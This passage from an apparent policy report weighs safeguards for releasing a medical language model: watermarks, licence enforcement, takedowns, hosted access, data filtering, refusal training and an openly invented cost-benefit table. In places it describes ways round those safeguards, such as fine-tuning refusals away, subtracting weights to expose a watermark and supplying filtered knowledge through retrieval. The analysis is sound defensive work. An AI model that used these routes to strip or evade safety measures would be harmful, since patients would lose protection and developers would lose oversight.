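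*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) presents a newer, more durable method. It marks a model by altering the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. A detector then compares how likely a passage is under the marked and unmarked versions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it recognised nearly all passages from marked models that had not been changed further. After a marked Llama 2 model was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all its news-style passages, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions.

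The method requires the developer to keep the unmarked weights secret, because anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The hospital laboratory began with a public model, so it should not rely on this method if its own training barely changed the last layer.

Fine-tuning weakens a watermark most in the subject area of the new training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection in that area fell from about 98% to 15–25%, compared with 28–40% elsewhere. The paper's training method helps a watermark survive merging, in which users combine the weights of several models. But a pharmacy that fine-tuned a model on medicine leaflets would still weaken the watermark most in the model's answers about medicines.

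The laboratory can partly make up for weak detection by collecting many replies. If the detector recognises 20% of marked replies and wrongly flags 1% of others, it should flag about four of 20 replies from the laboratory's model. It would flag four or more of 20 replies from an unrelated model only about 4 times in 100,000, if the errors are independent. The replies would have to be fairly long, since the studies used passages of about 200 tokens. Bakshi and colleagues also warn that their detector's scores vary with the source of unmarked text, so the laboratory should measure the false-alarm rate on other pharmacy chatbots.

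A fingerprint or watermark can show which model wrote a pharmacy's replies to customers, but rarely what the pharmacy uses the model for. For example, the result would be the same whether or not a pharmacist checked every reply before a customer saw it. A match also doesn't show that the pharmacy ever accepted the terms set by the laboratory that released the model.

### Private requests and public corrections

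A private request takes an hour or two of staff time and suits a careless deployer, who may stop once someone explains the problem. The laboratory should ask which model the product uses before alleging a breach, because it may be wrong. Under Google's terms for MedGemma, a delay in using a right does not waive it. The laboratory should copy this term so that it can begin with a polite request without giving up its rights.

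A public correction takes little more effort, but a false accusation could harm an innocent firm and expose the laboratory to a legal claim. The laboratory can avoid most of this risk by describing only its own work and not naming the pharmacy. It can post that it tested the model on discharge summaries read by doctors and never on advice to patients.

Meta responded publicly to the best-known reported breach of its Llama policy. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, described a paper by six researchers, some from institutions under China's Academy of Military Science, who had fine-tuned an early Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records. The result was ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta forbids military use of its models, and its director of public policy called any use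 by China's military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta research executive doubted that so few records could achieve much.

Pomfret and Pang mention no further action by Meta, and note that Meta has limited ways to enforce its terms because the models are public. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also wrote that enforcement "remains a challenge". The reported breach was discovered because the researchers had published a paper that named their base model. A pharmacy that didn't disclose which model it used would be harder to find, but it depends on customers and a professional licence, so it would have more reason than a military institute to care about a public statement.

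### Reports to hosting platforms

If someone has reposted the model without its terms, the laboratory can ask the hosting platform to remove the copy. In August 2023, Hugging Face's content policy allowed it to restrict content that violated "an applicable License". *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Someone had fine-tuned the model from an open voice-conversion project whose licence prohibits "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face staff cited that term when they took the model down.

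Removal by the platform was quicker than a lawsuit, and nobody had to prove that the term was enforceable. But the platform decided for itself what counted as political. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. A platform could enforce a broad ban on "medical advice" just as unevenly, removing a harmless research model while missing a dangerous one. The laboratory's report should quote the exact term and explain how the reposted copy breaks it.

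Removing a model from a hosting site also doesn't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. When the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, users downloaded the models and posted them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Takedown notices*, a public index, lists 15 requests from June 2022 to July 2024, including some from Meta, Stability AI and the New York Times but none evidently from the developer of a medical model. The closest medical case concerns data. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that the data-sharing site Kaggle removed a set of images after a journal complained. Researchers had used Kaggle images to train a stroke-prediction model, although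 many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. The journal claimed copyright in its images, which is a firmer claim than copyright in model weights.

### Ending the licence

Google can end the HAI-DEF agreement for any breach, or if a regulator might deem Google a manufacturer. Users must still delete all copies after the agreement ends, so a pharmacy that kept the weights would be in breach even if it used them only for research. But the terms do not require proof of deletion or give Google a right to inspect the user's computers. They also do not specify what happens to people who received copies from that user.

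Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is violating the terms. It can do this when it runs the model itself, and it can block further downloads from its own pages, but it cannot disable a copy of the weights on an offline pharmacy server. Even if a developer supplied software that checked for permission, users could run the weights with different software.

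Ending the licence is therefore most useful against a firm that wants to stay within the law. It removes the firm's permission and gives its lawyers a reason to act. The hospital laboratory could use this clause:

> If you break these terms, we may end your licence by written notice. You have 14 days to correct the breach, but you must immediately stop any use that puts patients at risk. When the licence ends, you must delete the model and all derived models and confirm this in writing. You may keep one inactive copy if a regulator, a court or an injured patient may need it as evidence.

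The last sentence matters because deletion could destroy the best evidence of why a patient received a dangerous answer.

### Regulators and courts

Reporting the chatbot to a medical-device regulator takes more work, because staff have to assemble the evidence and may have to answer questions for months. But the regulator can look at what the pharmacy claims, what the chatbot tells customers and whether the product has the approval it needs, without deciding whether the licence is valid or whose model the pharmacy used. The pharmacy's licensing body may also want to know. A breach of the licence may not break device law, so the report should describe the danger to patients first and mention the licence only as background.

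A lawsuit is the most expensive option and, as discussed in the previous section, its outcome is uncertain even with good evidence. No developer of a medical model appears to have publicly enforced a use restriction, whether through a court, a platform or a terminated licence, though some may have succeeded with private letters. Until there is a public example, a pharmacy's lawyers may reasonably doubt that the laboratory will go beyond a letter.

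### A response plan for the pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take a double dose of a blood thinner after missing one, and the customer forwards the reply to the laboratory. An employee has mentioned online that the chatbot uses the laboratory's model. Because the reply could injure someone, the laboratory should telephone the pharmacy and alert the regulator the same day, before it has confirmed which model the chatbot uses. For a less urgent breach, it can take the steps in order, starting with the least expensive.

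| Step | Evidence needed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Dated screenshots of the pharmacy's claims, the questions and the full replies | Have a second person repeat the questions and save the results |
| Private request | A reasonable ground for suspicion, such as the employee's remark | Ask which model the chatbot uses, who supplied it and whether a pharmacist checks replies; allow ten working days |
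| Public correction | The laboratory's own test records | State on the model card what the tests covered, without naming the pharmacy |
| Platform report | A link to a reposted copy, a matching checksum or weight comparison, and the licence text | Ask the platform to restore the terms or remove the copy |
| Termination | A gate record showing acceptance, an admission or fingerprint match, and proof of unauthorised advice to the public | Give written notice and request confirmation of deletion |
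| Report to a regulator | The pharmacy's claims, the replies, any known injury and the result of a search for device approval | Send the file and offer to explain the model's limits |
| Lawsuit | All the evidence for termination, plus proof that the person who accepted the terms could bind the company, and of harm to the laboratory | Ask a lawyer whether a court order is worth the cost |

The laboratory should test the chatbot only with questions that an ordinary customer could ask, at least until a lawyer has read the website's terms. Sending thousands of automated prompts might breach those terms, which would be awkward when the laboratory is complaining about a licence breach. The laboratory should also keep the answers from the unrelated control models so that an outside expert can repeat the comparison.

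The pharmacy may reply that it bought the chatbot from a supplier and has never heard of the laboratory. The supplier may be listed in the gate record, and the laboratory should send it the private request too. While waiting for the supplier's answer, the pharmacy can switch off medicine advice and keep the chatbot for questions about opening hours. If the supplier shows that a different model wrote the replies, the laboratory has no licence claim, but it should still make sure the regulator has the reply about the blood thinner.

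## Comparing licences with other safeguards and choosing a combination

A licence lets the laboratory object to the pharmacy's chatbot only after customers have started using it. Other safeguards can take effect earlier. The laboratory can keep the weights on its own server, release them in stages, change what the model knows or how it answers, or test the model thoroughly and publish the results. These measures affect different deployers, and some stop working once someone copies the files.

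| Safeguard | Deployers it affects most | Does it survive copying? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with use restrictions | Careless ones who read it, and firms with assets to lose | The terms often get lost | Vague clauses deter some good projects |
| Hosted access | Careless and deliberate ones, if the host checks | Users have no files to copy | They must send text to the host and rely on its service |
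| Staged release | All of them, until the last stage | No, but the developer can fix early faults first | Delay |
| Removal of hazardous training data | Those who want the missing knowledge | Yes | They lose the knowledge too |
| Refusal training | Careless ones who run the model unchanged | Until someone trains the model further | The model also refuses some proper requests |
| Fine-tuning-resistant safeguards | Deliberate ones with little skill or money | Partly | The model may be harder to adapt |
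| Clinical validation with clear documentation | Careful ones, and careless ones who read it | The results still apply to unchanged copies, but the document may get lost | A wait for the results |

### Staged release and clinical validation

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people at each stage and looks for faults before moving to the next. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model nine months later. The hospital laboratory could run its summariser on its own wards, then let three partner hospitals use it under contract, and publish the weights only if clinicians at all four found few dangerous omissions. The laboratory would probably discover the missing blood thinners while it could still correct every copy. But it should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, or the stages will only delay it.

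Clinical validation means testing a model on the task the developer offers it for, with the people who will use it. The Kenyan trial and the study of UK adults described earlier are examples. Validation helps careful hospitals most, because they learn where the model works and can limit their own tests to local differences. A start-up may ignore the results, but a model card that opens with "tested only on summaries that doctors read" is hard to misunderstand. The results stop applying when someone fine-tunes the model, so a hospital that fine-tunes it has to test it again.

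### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can filter the training text so that the model never learns a hazardous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models resisted later training on the missing material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Since every copy lacks the knowledge, this protection does not depend on anyone passing on a licence.

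The method suits knowledge that is dangerous, rare and of little use to most people. A model can summarise a hospital stay without information on how to make a pathogen more harmful. Ordinary medical advice is different because the hazard comes from the same ability that makes the model useful. A model needs information about why patients take blood thinners, and what can happen if they stop, to detect that a summary omits one. The pharmacy's chatbot uses the same information when a customer asks about a missed dose.

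Filtering could even make the chatbot more dangerous, because a model that has never read about doses may still answer a customer's question about a missed dose, just as fluently but less accurately. The developer mainly fears a wrong answer in that case, whereas with a biological weapon the fear is a correct answer, so a model that knows less is safer.

Some medical material is easier to separate from what a model needs to learn. A model can learn to write summaries without learning patients' names, so removing the names before training barely affects its usefulness. Removing whole notes may make the model less accurate, but the laboratory can measure the loss and decide whether it is acceptable.

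Filtering has two practical limits for the laboratory. The laboratory started from a public model already trained on a great deal of medical text, and it cannot afford to train a replacement from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question. Many medical products do this, for example by looking up a drug's official leaflet, so a start-up could restore most of the missing dosing knowledge without changing the weights.

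### Refusals and attempts to make them last

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, with suitable refusals. The laboratory could train its summariser to refer anyone who asks about a dose to a pharmacist. Even a deployer who never opened the licence would then see the refusal during the first demonstration. But a model usually cannot tell who is asking, so it would also refuse a ward doctor who asked about a dose.

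Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training can also weaken them by accident. A pharmacy that fine-tunes the model on medicine leaflets should therefore check that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested some of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in the test could make a safeguard look much weaker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cited earlier, still treats resistance to tampering as unsolved in 2026. These methods may make misuse slower and more expensive, which helps against abusers with little skill. A developer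 should not release a model that would be dangerous without them. It should also check that hospitals can still adapt the model, since that is often the reason for publishing the weights.

### MedLM, a hosted service that barred clinical use

Hosted access avoids the problem of altered weights because users never receive the weights. In December 2023 Google launched MedLM, a family of hosted medical models for answering questions and drafting summaries. Only approved customers could use the models, and they had to discuss their plans with Google's product team before putting one into production.

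Even with this control, Google did not allow clinical use. Google's model card, *MedLM*, rules out using the model to diagnose or treat patients, or anywhere in their direct care. Customers also could not use it to give medical advice or in any product that needed a device regulator's approval, but they could use it for non-clinical research, scheduling and other administrative work. Google's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* had already barred its health previews from clinical practice in 2023, before the product was named MedLM.

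The boundary between permitted and prohibited uses was not obvious. Tech Observer reported that HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company, used MedLM to help with medical documentation in its emergency departments. This fits the intended use on the model card, which covers draft summaries that a clinician reviews and approves, although many people would call it clinical work. Google made the rule easier to apply by giving examples. Customers could draft a summary of a patient's visit, but they could not analyse a patient's records to produce a list of follow-up actions or treatment options. Visit summaries often end with a list of follow-up actions, so a careful customer would still have had to ask whether a draft could include one.

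The technical controls did not check for clinical use. *MedLM API*, Google's documentation for programmers, lists adjustable filters that blocked harassment, hate speech, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. In its sample exchange, the question is what causes ringworm, and the answer also describes symptoms and treatment. The software labels the answer "Health" but does not block it. This is reasonable, because the question alone does not show whether a medical student or a patient is asking. To enforce the ban on clinical use, Google would have had to find out how its customers were using the answers.

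In the 2025 terms for its cloud services, Google promised not to keep prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to produce the answer, unless the customer agrees. Hospitals need such a promise before they can send patient records to a provider, but it may leave the provider with few conversations to examine if it suspects a breach of its terms. The provider could resolve this by letting each hospital keep its own logs and requiring the hospital to show a sample to an independent clinician.

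The same terms let Google suspend a customer immediately if it suspects a breach of its age limits or of its rules on imitating Google's models, but that clause does not mention the health restriction. Google has other powers to suspend customers, including one on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" that it added in October 2024, according to its change log. A hosted service therefore still needs clear terms, although its operator can enforce them more easily than a developer who has published the weights.

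MedLM probably closed less than two years after its launch. A reply in *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a thread on Google's community forum, announced that the service was deprecated and that access would end on 29 September 2025. However, Google's *MedLM models overview* still described it as available in August 2026 and carried no notice of closure. Any hospital still using MedLM in September 2025 would have had to find another model and repeat its tests, whereas a hospital with downloaded weights could have kept its tool running.

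Google's 2025 terms barred clinical use of all its generative AI cloud services, not just MedLM. Google's log shows no change to that rule up to July 2026, though it gives only summaries. A customer who moved from MedLM to one of Google's general hosted models would therefore have faced the same restriction, but one who downloaded MedGemma would not, because its terms contain no general ban on clinical use. Google thus allows more with downloaded weights, which it cannot recall, than with a hosted service it can switch off. The likely reason is legal exposure. Google runs the hosted model for every request, whereas a company that builds a product on MedGemma runs the model itself and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

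### Medical GPTs in OpenAI's store

OpenAI's GPT Store is an example of a hosted service open to almost anyone. Users can publish their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing a name, description, instructions and sample questions. The model stays on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can review and remove GPTs.

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store with 171 medical keywords over three days in January 2026. After removing irrelevant results by hand, they had 6,233 medical GPTs. They assessed 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom.

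The researchers based the policy assessment on each GPT's public listing (its name, description and sample questions). They gave this text to another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a clause from OpenAI's policies and a scoring guide. Gemini returned a risk score covering unsafe health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activities. A clustering program then divided the scores into high and low groups, with the boundary at 0.45. The share above the boundary was 54.3% in the top tier, 48.0% in the middle tier and 33.6% in the bottom tier.

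These figures depend on several choices by the researchers:

- **Listings.** A GPT called "Instant Diagnosis AI" may score badly even if it sends every user to a doctor, while one with a modest description may give reckless advice.
- **Rules.** Ogundoyin and colleagues found OpenAI's policies vague, for example on whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable. They wrote more precise rules, so a "violation" is a breach of their interpretation.
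- **Threshold.** A program told to find two groups will find two, even if every GPT complies. Experts did review GPTs with scores from 0.35 to 0.55 and mostly agreed with the boundary.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also report that human reviewers agreed with the automated scores in 89.5–92.0% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9479. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and so cannot be higher than the raw agreement. The paper describes the top tier as slightly lower in risk than the others, although that tier has the largest share above the threshold.

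Popular GPTs make up two-thirds of the sample but only about a sixth of the 6,233 GPTs, so the combined rate of 49.8% is not an estimate for the whole store. The store's rate would be about 37% if the GPTs outside the top 1,000 resembled the bottom tier, and about 49% if they resembled the middle tier.

Even if half the flagged listings were harmless, about a quarter of the sample would still breach the policy. OpenAI could have removed them all, so hosting a model does not stop breaches unless somebody looks for them. Users will not do this checking, and Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation among the top 1,000 GPTs between the accuracy of answers and either the number of conversations or the reviews.

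A host can see how much each application is used, so it knows which to review first. Only 121 of the 6,233 GPTs had 10,000 or more conversations, and one person could review those in about three weeks, at an hour each. The developer of an open-weight model has no such figures and may never learn which application has the most patients.

Hosting a model also does not guarantee that patients' data stay with the host. Of the medical GPTs, 170 could exchange information with outside services, but Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a privacy policy for only 73 of them. The laboratory should prohibit such connections on its own service until it has checked the recipient.

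### What a restriction adds when other models perform similarly

Suppose the laboratory persuades the pharmacy to stop using its model, and the pharmacy downloads another one the same afternoon. Its customers are no safer unless the replacement is better. Researchers call the relevant comparison marginal risk. As Alkaeed and colleagues explain, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the term for the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create compared with closed models or with other technologies such as web search. The same comparison is useful for careless deployment:

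marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

The second term includes the harm that people would cause with other models. A restriction can prevent only harm that would not happen anyway.

Alkaeed and colleagues tested four models on a prescribing task to compare open-weight models with a proprietary one. They wrote 100 fictional patient profiles, 20 for each of five common drugs (warfarin, metformin, levothyroxine, lisinopril and omeprazole), and a clinician checked them. Each model judged whether the proposed drug was suitable or risky for the patient, and the researchers compared its answers with expert labels. They ran the test with and without passages retrieved from the drug's official product information.

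| Model | Accuracy without retrieval (95% interval) | Accuracy with retrieval (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, medical, open-weight | 0.850 (0.767–0.907) | 0.930 (0.863–0.966) |
| Llama 4 Scout, general, open-weight | 0.820 (0.733–0.883) | 0.900 (0.826–0.945) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, general, open-weight | 0.810 (0.722–0.875) | 0.890 (0.814–0.937) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, general, proprietary | 0.780 (0.689–0.850) | 0.930 (0.863–0.966) |

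The intervals overlap in both columns, so the experiment does not establish which model is best. Mistral Small 3.2 has an Apache 2.0 licence with no use restrictions, and it was correct for only four fewer patients in 100 than MedGemma. A start-up that found MedGemma's terms inconvenient could switch to Mistral Small 3.2 and lose little accuracy on this task.

Retrieval raised every model's accuracy by at least 8 percentage points, more than the 7-point gap between the best and worst models without it. Whether a start-up supplies the product information may therefore matter more to patients than which weights it chooses. However, two reviewers who rated a sample of responses without knowing which model had written each one gave Llama and MedGemma lower average scores with retrieval than without it.

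The experiment tested a narrow task, and the overall score hides some weaknesses. Without retrieval, MedGemma was right about contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) in 35% of cases, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although MedGemma's overall score was higher. The experiment also used five common drugs and tidy profiles, so its results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a worried customer who forgets to mention half of what they take.

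A medical model can even be worse than a general one. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked the store's GPTs and ten open medical models from 2022 to 2024 to answer questions from medical exams, and had Gemini score the answers from 0 to 1. The GPTs averaged 0.924 and the open medical models 0.456. The main danger with such an old model is that a start-up will choose it because its name sounds medical, so a warning that better models exist would help more than a download gate.

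Some restrictions can still help when other public models perform similarly. Patients may trust a model more if it carries a hospital's name, and the hospital can refuse to let a symptom checker use that name. A restriction may also persuade a careless founder to drop the product instead of switching to another model. The risk of leaking patient records, by contrast, comes almost entirely from this release, because no other public model should contain the laboratory's ward notes.

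The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a free general model writes discharge summaries just as well, hospitals lose little when the laboratory keeps its own model private. The laboratory should therefore compare its model with the best unrestricted one before spending months on the release.

### A release decision with invented numbers

The laboratory expects 1,000 deployments if it releases the model without safeguards. Suppose 700 are careful, 250 are careless and 50 are deliberate violations. These numbers and all those below are invented to show how the decision works.

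The laboratory judges that preventing one unsafe deployment is worth losing three careful ones. It also has to allow for violators who cause the same harm with another model, and calls their share *s*. Each safeguard then gets this score:

score = 3 × unsafe deployments stopped × (1 − s) − careful deployments lost

For example, it assumes that a licence with a click-through gate stops 30% of careless deployments (75) but no deliberate ones, and puts off 1% of careful users (7). If no violator switches to another model, the score is 3 × 75 − 7 = 218. If 60% switch, the score falls to 3 × 75 × 0.4 − 7 = 83.

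| Safeguard | Careful lost (of 700) | Careless stopped (of 250) | Deliberate stopped (of 50) | Score, s = 0 | Score, s = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with click-through gate | 7 | 75 | 0 | 218 | 83 |
| Validation and clear documentation | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 60 |
| Refusal training | 35 | 75 | 5 | 205 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning-resistant refusals | 70 | 75 | 15 | 200 | 38 |
| Removal of treatment knowledge | 420 | 150 | 20 | 90 | −216 |
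| Hosted access with active monitoring | 210 | 200 | 40 | 510 | 78 |
| Licence, gate, documentation and refusals together | 42 | 152 | 5 | 429 | 146 |

The last row assumes that the measures work independently. Of 250 careless deployments, 250 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 98 remain, so the combination stops 152. Staged release is left out of the table because it mainly changes when deployments happen. Hosted access loses many careful users because some hospitals cannot send records to an outside server and some need to adapt the weights.

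If no violators switch, hosted access is better than the open release with combined safeguards, by 510 to 429. If 60% switch, the open release is better, by 146 to 78. The better option changes when about a third of violators would switch. The laboratory can get a rough idea of this share by giving its test questions to a few unrestricted models. If they do nearly as well as its own model, most violators lose little by switching.

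The calculation assumes that careful hospitals do not switch. This is plausible for hospitals that chose the model because of the laboratory's tests, since they would have to repeat much of that work with another model. A careless start-up, which does no tests, can switch in an afternoon. Even if careful hospitals switched as readily as careless start-ups, every score would shrink in the same proportion and hosted access would still lead, by 204 to 172 at 60%.

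The result also depends on whether the host monitors its users. The table assumes that the host stops 80% of unsafe deployments. Even with no switching, the host would have to stop at least 71% to match the combined open release. The GPT Store study gives reason to doubt that a busy host stops that many. A laboratory that cannot pay someone to review deployments should enter a much lower figure.

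### Combinations for three kinds of release

For a model trained on published literature, an open-weight release with several modest safeguards is usually the best choice. The laboratory should first test the model with partner hospitals, then publish it with a narrow medical clause in the licence, a click-through gate and a model card that begins by describing the use that was tested. It can also train the model to refuse questions that clearly come from patients, as long as doctors can still use it for its intended task. Filtering out ordinary medical knowledge would do more harm than good. If tests show that the model adds a rare and dangerous ability that other open models lack, the laboratory should withhold the weights until it has removed that ability.

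For a model trained on patient records, the laboratory should remove names before training, test for leakage, and then share the weights through credentialed access or not at all. Hosting alone would not make a leaky model safe, because Ronaghi and colleagues recovered sensitive information through prompts alone. The hospital should give accounts only to staff who are already allowed to see the records, limit the number of requests, and keep its own logs.

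A patient-facing chatbot should normally be a hosted service, because its operator must be able to correct a dangerous answer for every user on the same day. Before launch, the operator should test it with members of the public and obtain any approval that device law requires. The service needs a clinician who reviews conversations, with patients' consent, and has the authority to switch it off. It should have a tested way to send emergencies to a human. Refusals are useful here because the operator controls the model and can check them after every update. If other clinics rely on the service, their contracts should require long notice before it closes, so they have time to test a replacement.

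An operator that builds the chatbot on another company's hosted model should read that company's terms before writing any code. In its 2025 cloud terms, Google prohibited using its hosted models to replace professional medical advice, however well the operator had tested the chatbot.
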